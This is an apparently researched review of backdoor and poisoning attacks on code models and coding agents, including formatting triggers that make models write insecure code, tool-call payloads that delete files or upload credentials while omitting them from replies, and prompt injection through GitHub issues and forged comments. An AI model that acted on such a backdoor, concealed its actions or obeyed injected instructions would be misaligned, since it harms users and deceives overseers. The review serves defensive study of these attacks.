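The 95% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the generated scripts, which most resemble the training data. The related real scripts are a better guide to what a developer would experience. On those, the CWE-20 backdoor is still very effective, scoring 0.909 + 0.942, or about 1.85, on the attacker's objective. The SQL injection backdoor scores about 1.34 on related scripts and 1.01 on random ones, where it barely works.

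The shop's search page would therefore have been a relatively poor target for this attack. Tran and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Coder's safety training explains the low figures for SQL injection. But on generated scripts, the other three models they poisoned also had lower rates for SQL injection than for most other flaws. The rate was about 72% for Llama 3.3 and the smallest model, close to the main model's 67%. Perhaps safe database queries are so common in real code that it is hard to train a model to stop writing them.

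Random scripts have fewer places where a particular flaw would naturally occur, since many programs don't use a database, for example. The 83.2% success rate for script injection on random scripts is therefore surprising. The original model never wrote this flaw in them, with or without the trigger. The poisoned model may have been adding web-page code to functions that had nothing to do with the web, which a programmer would probably notice. The success rate measures only whether CodeQL finds the flaw, not whether the new function works.

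In some cases, the poisoned models also wrote vulnerable code without the trigger more often than Tran and colleagues suggest. The researchers cite CWE-20, where the rate without the trigger rose by only 2.4 percentage points on related real scripts, and write that the other flaws gave similar results. But the rate for script injection rose from 1.2% to 9.5%. These figures come from unformatted code, so they don't show how the models would treat code in a different team's style.

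A fixed trigger phrase like the one in the earlier *Sleeper Agents* experiments was usually less effective than the formatting style. On real scripts related to command injection, the phrase succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the formatting style. For script injection, both succeeded 95.2% of the time.

The choice of style made a large difference. Most of the tests used Yapf, because its layout is the most distinctive of the five. With Black as the trigger, the model wrote command injection flaws in 84.6% of scripts that had the trigger and 48.4% of those that didn't. With Yapf, the figures were 93.0% and 24.4%. The Black version would be much harder to hide, because it would produce the flaw in about half of ordinary scripts of this kind.

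Poisoning also made the models worse at programming. The abstract puts the loss at less than 5% on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, and the main text gives an average of 5.4%. The paper's own results are worse:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 90.5% |
| Poisoned for CWE-20 | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Poisoned for CWE-22 | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Poisoned for CWE-78 | 79.9% | 80.7% |
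| Poisoned for CWE-79 | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| Poisoned for CWE-89 | 73.8% | 82.0% |

The poisoned models lose an average of 6.0 percentage points on HumanEval and 7.6 on MBPP. The figure of 5.4 in the text matches only the HumanEval loss of the CWE-20 model. The largest drop on HumanEval was 11.6 points, or 19 of its 164 exercises. A buyer who compared the poisoned checkpoint with the original would see a clear drop, so this attacker would have trouble advertising the model as an improvement.

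The attack also worked on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion and CodeQwen1.5 with 7 billion. In Tran and colleagues' results table, it succeeded more often on Llama than on the DeepSeek model for all five flaws, for example 71.7% against 27.5% for SQL injection. But they write that it was less successful on Llama, and credit Llama's extensive safety training. Either the table or the explanation must be wrong, so the experiment is no evidence that safety training protects a model from this attack.

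### Safety prompts, retraining and other defences

The easiest defence is to ask for secure code. Tran and colleagues put safety instructions in front of the prompts for the main model, but no success rate changed by more than 0.4 percentage points, and the rate for SQL injection stayed at 67.2%. The poisoned model had learned to answer according to the prompt's formatting, whatever else the prompt contained. By contrast, in Andročec's experiment with uncompromised agents, a paragraph of security requirements reduced scanner findings by 35%.

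The instructions were fairly general, though. They asked for validated inputs, trusted libraries and sanitised data, but didn't name a particular fix such as parameterised queries. A more specific request might work better.

A second defence, SVEN, puts a learned series of numbers in front of the prompt to steer the model towards secure code. It reduced the attack success rate to about 20%, but also reduced the share of code that compiled from 99% to 53%. Tran and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the code that didn't compile. If the 20% refers to all completions, that can't be the whole explanation, because only about 38% of the code that still compiled had the flaw. SVEN also lowered a clean model's score on programming exercises from 78.5% to 66.6%, which few teams would accept.

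The remaining two defences change the model's weights. One retrains the model on secure code, for which Tran and colleagues used 8,000 scripts. The other, BEEAR, is a form of adversarial training based on the assumption that a trigger shifts the model's internal state in a recognisable way. It trains the model to behave safely despite that shift. Tran and colleagues tested both defences only on CodeQwen1.5, because BEEAR needs a lot of computing power. The figures are success rates on generated scripts with the trigger.

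| Flaw | No defence | After retraining | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20 | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| CWE-22 | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| CWE-78 | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| CWE-79 | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| CWE-89 | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% |

Neither defence removed the backdoor, but the paper's text understates their effect. Tran and colleagues write that the attack's success rate stayed above 80% for every flaw under BEEAR, although it was 57.8% for SQL injection. They also write that the retrained model still produced vulnerable code more than 75% of the time, but for SQL injection it did so 60.2% of the time. A reduction of 12 to 15 percentage points is a real effect, though no team would want to rely on it.

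Retraining was meant to repair the model, but it raised the rate of command injection in ordinary work, without the trigger, from 22.3% to 41.6%.

In a further test, Tran and colleagues retrained the model on secure code in all five styles. The success rate for CWE-20 fell from 97.6% to 88.6%, and the false-trigger rate rose from 2.8% to 20.5%. Both rates for command injection exactly match those from the first retraining test. Two different experiments would be unlikely to produce identical results, so this may be a copying error.

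Changing the formatter's settings weakened the attack only slightly. With up to five settings altered, the attack's success rate for CWE-20 fell from about 97% to about 91%. If the attacker expected this and also trained on altered versions of the style, the rate stayed above 98%.

Tran and colleagues explain why BEEAR failed by comparing the main model's internal states for prompts with and without the trigger. The two groups overlapped almost completely in the early layers, so there was no clear shift for BEEAR to find. However, they tested BEEAR on the smaller model, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

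### CodeQL and the limits of the experiment

Tran and colleagues used CodeQL first to identify vulnerable training examples and later to determine which attacks had succeeded. A team that ran the same CodeQL queries on its finished code would therefore find every flaw they counted as a success, which makes the attack much less dangerous for that team than the success rates suggest.

CodeQL's double role in training and evaluation also makes the rates less certain. If CodeQL wrongly labels a safe pattern as a flaw, the model learns to write that pattern, and CodeQL then counts it as a successful attack. Tran and colleagues didn't report trying to exploit the code, so the 90.9% only measures how often CodeQL flagged it.

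Other scanners may detect far fewer of these flaws. CodeShield, a tool from Meta, detected about 74% of the command injection flaws but none of those for CWE-20, CWE-22 or CWE-79. It did no better on flaws that the model wrote without the trigger, so it probably doesn't cover these patterns well. Tran and colleagues interpret the misses as a sign of the attack's stealth, but nothing in the training disguised the flaws. An attacker who did disguise them, as Yan and colleagues did, might get past CodeQL too.

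*Poison with Style* tested only the completion of single functions. A coding agent might also repair the flaw after a scanner warning, or write whole new files, which have no formatting to serve as a trigger until the formatter has run. The paper gives no success rate for these cases, so its 90.9% doesn't measure how often a coding agent would leave the flaw in a finished pull request.

### Whether programmers notice the flaws

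In completion mode, the programmer can still reject the code. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested whether people reject vulnerable code. They tampered with what participants sent to ChatGPT and what they got back, without poisoning the model itself. One experiment used the account's saved instructions, and the other used a malicious browser extension. The participants had experience in programming and cybersecurity, but 7 of 8 missed the flaws in the first experiment and 10 of 13 missed them in the second.

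Together, that is 17 of 21 participants, or 81%. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%, but even 58% would be a problem for a team that depends on programmers to catch bad suggestions. The participants were also using a chat window, so the result may not apply to colleagues reviewing a pull request.

Ryu and colleagues consider this kind of tampering more realistic than poisoning, which they say researchers often study on the assumption that the attacker has inside access, though the attacker in *Poison with Style* doesn't need it. Ryu and colleagues also think criminals could fine-tune a model to write vulnerable code, since criminals already train and host malicious models for other purposes. But they judge taking over a user's account to be the easiest of the attacks they considered, partly because stolen passwords are for sale.

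### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as experiments. The closest thing to a real case involves DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model writes less secure code when the prompt mentions subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

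CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 different descriptions of the customer and repeated each combination five times, a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model rated the security of the code. In a sample of 85 responses, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable. When the prompt contained no sensitive words, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

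The words about Tibet raised the rate of vulnerable code by 8 percentage points, a much weaker effect than that of a trained backdoor. The trigger in *Poison with Style* raised the rate for CWE-20 by 85 points over untriggered prompts.

Even that increase is open to doubt. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking example, since the report gives no such figure for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each description of the customer. If the 19% also rests on 250 responses, a gap of 8 points or more would appear by chance in about 1.5% of comparisons. Chance alone would then produce one or two such gaps in 120 comparisons, which supports Uren's suspicion.

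CrowdStrike reports that several descriptions had statistically significant effects, including mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. An earlier set of its results, which the Washington Post reported, showed a larger effect. According to *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* in Tom's Hardware, 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system had flaws, rising to 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State. This 19-point gap would be hard to explain as chance if it came from a similar number of responses.

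An attempt to reproduce the effect failed. In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes several versions of the test. The main one compared two of the sensitive subjects with a neutral one on 20 tasks, five times each, and gersonkroiz reports no noticeable difference.

The replication is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. Comparing 100 responses with another 100 would often miss a real increase of 8 points. The replication also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without sensitive words, which left little room for an increase. One reader of the post checked the responses and agreed that the code was that insecure. CrowdStrike's 19% must therefore come from easier tasks or a more lenient standard, but its report omits too many details to tell which. The researchers who ran the replication also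 warn that they have no security background and that their method may be at fault.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the cause, if the effect is real. The Washington Post considered deliberate sabotage as well as more innocent explanations, such as a shortage of training material about programming in Tibet. DeepSeek had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model negative associations with certain groups, and that these affected the code it wrote.

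The model's refusals partly fit that explanation. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after it had already worked out a detailed plan, so its training clearly affected how it treats the group. The large effect for the Islamic State also fits, because hostility to that organisation is not limited to China. None of this is direct evidence about why the code got worse, and Uren also treats the explanation as speculation.

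The cause matters less to a company using the model than the size of the effect in its own work. CrowdStrike recommends testing an agent in the environment where it will run, because a general benchmark would not include the company's name, location or customers.

### Misalignment after training on insecure code

CrowdStrike's explanation draws on research into "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on answers containing insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

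In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. So the flaws in the code alone don't explain the change. A model trained to give people insecure code without warning may learn something more general about how to treat them.

The finding by Betley and colleagues supports CrowdStrike's explanation only by analogy. They trained models on insecure code and saw bad behaviour in other areas, whereas CrowdStrike proposes that political training led to insecure code.

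The result bears more directly on poisoned code models because one of the two models with the strongest effects, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, was also the main model in *Poison with Style*. An attacker who trained it to write flaws might therefore also make it hostile in conversation, which would soon make its users suspicious. But half of the attacker's training examples are secure code, and the insecure half always comes with the trigger, so the hostility might appear only when prompts are in the trigger style. Tran and colleagues measured their poisoned models' ordinary behaviour only with programming exercises, which would not show whether the models had become hostile in conversation.

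## Models poisoned to issue harmful commands

A harmful tool call takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, unlike a flaw in the code an agent writes. Suppose the agent repairing the shop's search page runs on a backdoored model and encounters the trigger when it opens a file in step 3. If the model responds with a command that deletes the project, the harness runs it before the agent has edited any code, and rejecting the edit later won't restore the files.

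A scanner that checks the finished code won't find this payload either, because the command need not appear there. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) point out in *BadAgent* that an agent's output may not look harmful as text until a tool acts on it.

The agent's privileges limit the damage a harmful command can do. Syros and colleagues divide the possible harms into violations of confidentiality (stealing data), integrity (taking control of the machine) and availability (destroying files). They also distinguish payloads that end the task, such as deleting the project, from payloads that run alongside it. The second kind is harder to notice, because the agent still does what the user asked and its closing message can leave out the extra command.

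### Triggers in requests and in tool results

Research on this attack began in 2024 with simpler agents. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) distinguished triggers in the user's request, which is in the context from the start, from triggers in an observation the agent receives later, such as a search result.

They tested both on a shopping agent built on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. In one version, any request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas products. In the other, the agent searched normally but bought Adidas sneakers whenever they appeared in the results. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 100 test requests.

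| Poisoned examples | Trigger in the request | Trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

Even the clean model chose Adidas for 9% of requests. A trigger in the search results was harder for the model to react to, which makes sense because the model has to carry out some normal steps before changing its behavior. Ordinary customers set off both backdoors without knowing it, so the attacker never has to contact the agent.

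Yang and colleagues also describe a "Thought-Attack", in which the agent's intermediate steps change but its final answer stays correct. They trained an agent to use one translation service whenever a user asked for a translation. The user gets a good translation, but whoever runs that service can read the text. The trigger was the user's request and the attack changed the intermediate steps, although Syros and colleagues describe it as a trigger in the model's reasoning.

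Wang and colleagues tested more destructive payloads, including a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. They poisoned three models of 6 to 13 billion weights for tasks in an operating system, on websites and in an online shop. The attacker either types the trigger into the agent's input (an "active" attack) or leaves it in a web page or product listing for the agent to read (a "passive" attack). The attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time, and the payload never appeared without the trigger.

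The test sets were probably small. Every success rate for the operating-system task is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases. Even a perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 86%. Wang and colleagues needed no more than 500 malicious examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

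An attacker can also poison the training data without altering it directly. AI companies often record a strong agent at work and train a smaller one on the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger and hidden instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that the strong agent read. The agent followed the instructions, and its harmful actions entered the training data as if they were good examples. In one test, this produced 200 poisoned recordings out of 4,000. The researchers report that a small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user data in over 80% of tasks.

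### How Kerkoporta plants the backdoor

Agents in the earlier experiments typically wrote their actions as text in a format that only one framework could read. Current harnesses use standard tool calls, so a harmful call that one harness accepts may well work in another. Syros and colleagues built *Kerkoporta* around this change and tested it on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act.

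The attacker loses control of the model after publishing it and can't choose the victim's harness, but can learn how the common harnesses work. Anyone who runs a harness with a local model can see every instruction and tool definition the harness sends, even if the harness is proprietary. The trigger is a fixed piece of text that reaches the model through a tool result, for example as a file name or part of a file's contents.

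To make the training data, Syros and colleagues had a much larger model solve about 2,400 programming tasks in Claude Code. They then altered copies of some records so that the trigger appeared in a tool result and the model responded with the payload.

If the payload always follows a list of files in such data, the model may learn to issue it after any list of files, with or without the trigger. Syros and colleagues therefore paired each poisoned example with a counterfactual that has the same task and tool result but no trigger or payload. Without using the trigger, a model can do no better on such a pair than to give the payload a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on each example. Training therefore favours using the trigger, which can bring both losses close to zero.

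Syros and colleagues don't report a model trained without counterfactuals, so their experiment doesn't show how much the counterfactuals help. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *SilentCall*, where they varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models issued the payload in at most 2% of conversations without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

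Fine-tuning also made the models in *Kerkoporta* worse at programming. They ran out of time more often, probably because they had copied the larger model's long reasoning. Syros and colleagues recovered some of the lost performance with a short round of reinforcement learning on 100–200 tasks, in which the model learned from its own attempts instead of another model's solutions.

Two studies of forgetting help explain this choice. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), a model forgets more the further training moves its output probabilities from the original model's, and reinforcement learning moves them less than fine-tuning does for the same gain on a new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to training on the model's own recent attempts. In its experiments, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm preserved old skills as well as a more elaborate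 one, and fine-tuning on regularly refreshed attempts also caused little forgetting.

Both studies compared ways of teaching a new task, and neither tried to restore skills that a model had lost. They better explain why the second stage does not remove the backdoor. Reinforcement learning changes the model relatively little, and if the trigger never appears in the practice tasks, training neither rewards nor penalizes the payload. The attack's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the model with 4 billion weights (4B) and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the one with 9 billion (9B). Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved an agent's ordinary work without removing its backdoor.

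### Results in familiar and unfamiliar projects

Syros and colleagues poisoned two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with one payload for each kind of harm. They first tested the models on tasks like those in the training data, then on five open-source projects absent from it. In these projects, they gave the agent a harmless request, such as summarising the project or describing how its tests were organised, and placed the trigger where the agent was likely to read it.

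The table gives the attack success rates in Claude Code at poison rates of 25% and 50%.

| Payload | Model | Familiar tasks, 25% | Unfamiliar projects, 25% | Familiar tasks, 50% | Unfamiliar projects, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project's files | 4B | 95.3% | 63.4% | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| Delete the project's files | 9B | 100.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Leak the user's later commands | 4B | 92.2% | 32.7% | 85.9% | 94.8% |
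| Leak the user's later commands | 9B | 95.3% | 58.4% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Give the attacker remote access | 4B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| Give the attacker remote access | 9B | 96.9% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 89.0% |

At the lower rate, the backdoor worked almost every time on familiar tasks but only 32.7–63.4% of the time in unfamiliar projects, so testing only familiar tasks would have made the attack seem much more reliable than it was. At the higher rate, it worked 84.1–94.8% of the time in unfamiliar projects.

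Results varied widely between projects. With 25% poison, the 4B model never issued any of the three payloads in one project but issued them in 90–95% of runs in another. Most failures at this poison rate happened because the model did not react to the trigger. When it did issue the payload, the command nearly always worked.

These rates cover only runs in which the agent actually came across the trigger. The chance of harm in a given run is

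P(harm) = P(agent reads the trigger) × P(model issues the payload, given the trigger) × P(payload works).

At the higher poison rate, the agent using the 4B model with the payload that leaks commands read the trigger in 90 of 100 runs, and the attack succeeded in 85. The 94.8% in the table is the average of the five projects' success rates, counting only runs in which the agent read the trigger. The researchers chose tasks that would lead the agent to the trigger. In ordinary use, an agent might work for weeks without opening the file that contains it.

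False triggering was rare. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the payload never appeared in clean runs, which lacked the trigger. The exception was the 9B model trained at the higher poison rate to give the attacker remote access, which did so in 5 of 20 clean runs in one project. Each combination had 100 clean runs, so the true rate could still be nearly 3% even where the payload never appeared. The runs also repeated the same five tasks, which are far less varied than a developer's daily work.

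### Transfer to other harnesses

All the training data came from Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in Codex and in Pi, an open-source harness.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

Pi's tool for running commands closely resembles Claude Code's. Codex expects the command in a different form, and Syros and colleagues think this explains the attack's lower success rates there. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why, in one project, the attack succeeded in 6.7% of the 4B model's Codex runs and 100% of the 9B model's.

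The rates for Claude Code differ from the main results for both payloads that run alongside the task, so they presumably come from separate runs. If so, differences of a few percentage points between conditions mean little.

An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness. In another experiment, the models learned to issue the payload only if the trigger was present and the harness offered a tool unique to Claude Code. When both conditions were met, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of runs with the 4B model and 95.0% with the 9B model. It never succeeded in Pi, or in Claude Code after the researchers removed the tool. A company that tested such a model in a different harness, or in a version of Claude Code without that tool, could include the exact trigger in its tests and still find nothing wrong.

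### Whether a poisoned model can beat the clean one

Syros and colleagues say that their poisoned models can outperform the clean baseline, which would give people a reason to download them. They measured this on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, and on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | TerminalBench-Lite without timed-out runs | SWE-bench Verified |
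|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 4B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 37.9% | 38.1% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 58.4% | 40.9% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 51.3% | 54.3% |
| 9B, after poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 50.5% | 47.4% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |

On the full scores, only the 4B model beat its original version, and only on TerminalBench-Lite. The 9B model scored 4.4 points lower than its original version on that benchmark and 7 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, where reinforcement learning had brought no improvement.

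The 9B model scores higher on TerminalBench-Lite only if timed-out runs, which a user would count as failures, are excluded. Excluding them favours a model that times out often, because runs on hard tasks are more likely to time out, leaving easier tasks in the average. If timed-out runs scored close to zero, the two averages imply that the 9B model timed out in about 37% of runs after reinforcement learning, compared with about 20% for the original.

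The 4B model's gain of 4.6 points is also small, and could be partly due to chance. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports standard errors of about 2 points on the same benchmark, even after averaging three trials.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the clean models had no matching reinforcement learning. Neither the main text nor the appendices of *Kerkoporta* include a clean model that went through the same two stages of training. The 4B model may therefore have gained from the reinforcement learning, and a clean model given the same training might have gained more.

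Ivison and colleagues' results make that likely. They applied reinforcement learning to the clean Qwen3.5-9B, and its score on TerminalBench-Lite rose from 49.4% to 65.6% with their own tasks and to 60.2% with tasks from SWE-Smith. Syros and colleagues drew their practice tasks from SWE-Smith and an earlier version of Ivison and colleagues' collection. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Ivison and colleagues used a different harness, trained for up to 500 steps instead of 22, and reported the checkpoint that did best on this benchmark. Still, their results show that the clean model could improve substantially.

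The missing control matters less to the attacker because most people would compare the new model with the original, not with a clean model that had the same extra training. The publisher of the 4B model could truthfully advertise a higher score on TerminalBench-Lite than the original's, but an honest comparison would discourage buyers from choosing the 9B model.

### A backdoor set off by the date

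*SilentCall* includes one of the controls that *Kerkoporta* lacks. Pallakonda and colleagues generated about 9,000 programming conversations and made two copies of each. The clean copy was dated before 2026, while the poisoned copy was dated in 2026 and had one extra command that uploads the user's credentials. They trained some models on both copies and others only on the clean ones.

The poisoned models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, issued the extra command in at least 99.6% of conversations dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of earlier ones. The models trained only on clean copies never issued it. At both sizes, the poisoned models were about as good as the clean ones at choosing the correct command for the user's request. The larger poisoned model lost 6–8 points on a test of tool use, but its clean counterpart lost a similar amount, so the cause was fine-tuning, not the poison. Fine-tuning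 itself may also explain the damage in *Kerkoporta*.

The poisoned models almost never mentioned the upload in their replies to the user, whereas the original model mentioned it in over 90% of replies when the researchers placed the same command and its result in its context. The poisoned models had learned to omit it because the replies in their poisoned training examples were copied unchanged from clean conversations and so never mentioned the command.

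Pallakonda and colleagues then trained 161 models on different amounts of data. None acquired the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and most of the models that did acquire it had 1,000 or more. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In *Kerkoporta* the amount of clean data was fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together and their effects can't be separated.

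Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four models trained on the same amounts of data, but with different random starting points, had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Syros and colleagues report one result for each condition, so some of the differences they found between models and payloads may be due to chance in training.

The 99.6% success rate reported by Pallakonda and colleagues is not directly comparable with the rates in *Kerkoporta*. They counted an attack as successful when the model issued the command, whether or not it would have worked, and their test conversations came from the same source as the training data. In *Kerkoporta*, success rates were also high on familiar tasks and were lower only in unfamiliar projects.

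### Whether later training removes the backdoor

A company that downloads a model often fine-tunes it on its own data, which might erase a backdoor by accident. Wang and colleagues tested this by retraining their poisoned models on clean examples of the same tasks. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success by training a second backdoor into the model. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they give the second backdoor a trigger of their own and then train the model to ignore it. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, adding the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. Training the model to ignore the second trigger removed nearly all the rest. In 35 of the 40 runs the researchers examined in detail, the original attack's success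 rate fell below 5%.

This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because ordinary clean examples contain no trigger, so training on them doesn't push the model to change how it reacts to one. The new method is only a partial fix, though. Adding a second backdoor erased only about 36% of the original backdoors when the attacker had planted two to four at once. Even after a successful repair, the model's internal states still showed traces of the original trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't check whether the repair worked.

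### What limits the attack

*Kerkoporta* used models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and nobody knows how well the method would work on the much larger models behind most commercial agents. Neither the 4B model nor the 9B model was consistently easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, larger models were more vulnerable, but the largest had only 4 billion weights.

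The high poison rate restricts some attackers more than others. If all 2,400 original records were clean, a rate of 50% means about 1,200 poisoned examples. Someone who assembles the whole dataset and publishes the model can easily include that many, but a contractor who contributes a few examples to another company's dataset could hardly reach that rate unnoticed.

Another weakness of the attack is its trigger, a fixed, unusual piece of text that someone has to get into a file the victim's agent will read. An attacker could put it in a popular software package, but anyone who learned the text could then search for it. If the trigger is a date, the attacker doesn't have to plant any text, but the backdoor activates in nearly every session from then on, which gives users many chances to notice the extra commands. Syros and colleagues also cite a 2026 attack by Wen and colleagues that uses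 the length of the input as the trigger, which leaves no suspicious text to find.

The poisoned examples in *Kerkoporta* also trained the models to mention the trigger and the payload in their reasoning, before and after issuing the command. Without these remarks, the success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. A person reading the reasoning, or a program searching it for such remarks, could therefore have detected the attack.

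Defenders shouldn't count on this, because the 9B model still issued the payload in 60.9% of familiar tasks without the remarks. Pallakonda and colleagues added no such remarks to their examples, and their backdoor worked almost every time on conversations like those in training. Syros and colleagues also cite Severi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to produce the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless.

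Syros and colleagues report success rates for agents that work unattended. They did not study agents whose users approve each command, and a careful user might reject a command that deletes the project. But Pallakonda and colleagues expect people to stop checking once a model has given them good results for a while, and a backdoored model gives good results until the trigger appears.

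## Attacks on agents whose model is sound

An attacker can make a coding agent install malware or merge bad code without changing the model's weights. They can write text that misleads a sound model, or tamper with the plugins and extensions around it. The first method, prompt injection, is open to anyone who can post a comment on GitHub, and researchers have studied it heavily. Maloyan and Namiot's (2026) survey of prompt injection against coding assistants draws on 78 studies.

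### Why a model can't reliably tell data from instructions

A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and can tell them apart only through its training. A parameterised database query, by contrast, keeps the command separate from data such as a customer's name.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the consequence formally. Let I be the instructions from the user and the harness. Let D_T be data that outsiders can't write, such as the name GitHub puts above a comment, and D_U data that they can, such as the comment itself. If an attacker adds text A to the comment, an ordinary prompt injection succeeds when

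f(I, D_T, D_U ⊕ A) ≈ f(I ⊕ A, D_T, D_U).

The model then acts about as it would if the user had typed A.

A coding agent can't solve this by ignoring every instruction it finds in its data, because much of its work is following such instructions. An issue describes what to change, a project's introductory file explains how to install it, and an error message often includes a suggested command. Suppose the report about O'Brien also includes a request to install a small package that reproduces the crash. The developer told the agent to resolve the issue, so the request seems to fall within the task. Whether installing the package is safe depends on who made it, and the agent can't learn that from the wording of the issue.

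### Malicious issues

Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, tested requests of this kind on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. They turned six genuine issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, into 696 malicious versions, according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*. Some versions had the harmful request in the issue itself, and others had it in a comment, a PDF, a web page, a source file or the description of an image. They ran each version on six combinations of agent and model, and the agent carried out the harmful action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs (66.5%).

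Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests*, gives the success rate for each type of request.

| What the attacker asked for | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a disguised package | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's own settings to weaken its protections | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that contacts the attacker | 59.8% |
| Start thousands of processes | 24.9% |

The agents installed the package almost every time, probably because adding a dependency is a normal part of fixing a bug. The 66.5% figure is the average of these four rates. It would be about 80% without the last type of attack, so it reflects the researchers' choice of attacks more than the danger of a typical malicious issue.

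The model made a large difference. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 carried out 41.1% of the requests, while Codex Desktop carried out 73.6% with GPT-5.4 and 84.8% with the older GPT-5.3 Codex. The model explicitly refused in 82.9% of the 1,400 runs where the attack failed. In the rest, it treated the request's source as untrusted. Vaughan reports no attack that the harness itself blocked.

All 696 versions in these tests are based on just six issues, so they are much less informative than 696 independent ones. The developer's request was also the same every time. The models are no longer current, and OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August 2026.

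An agent can also start work on an issue that no developer has chosen for it. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports on research which found that, in the automated workflows Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer for their agents, a single malicious GitHub issue could let an attacker run code, steal credentials or compromise the software the project releases. All three companies have released mitigations, but other organisations with similar default settings may still be vulnerable.

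### Forged authors and forged tool results

A cautious developer might tell the agent to follow only advice from the project's maintainers. Choi and colleagues found a way around that instruction. Their attacker posts a comment containing text that imitates the end of one comment and the start of another under a maintainer's name. GitHub's tool correctly returns a single comment by a stranger, but the model interprets it as two, attributes the second to a maintainer, and runs the recommended command.

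Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. In the notation above, it succeeds when

f(I, D_T, D_U ⊕ A) ≈ f(I, D_T ⊕ A, D_U).

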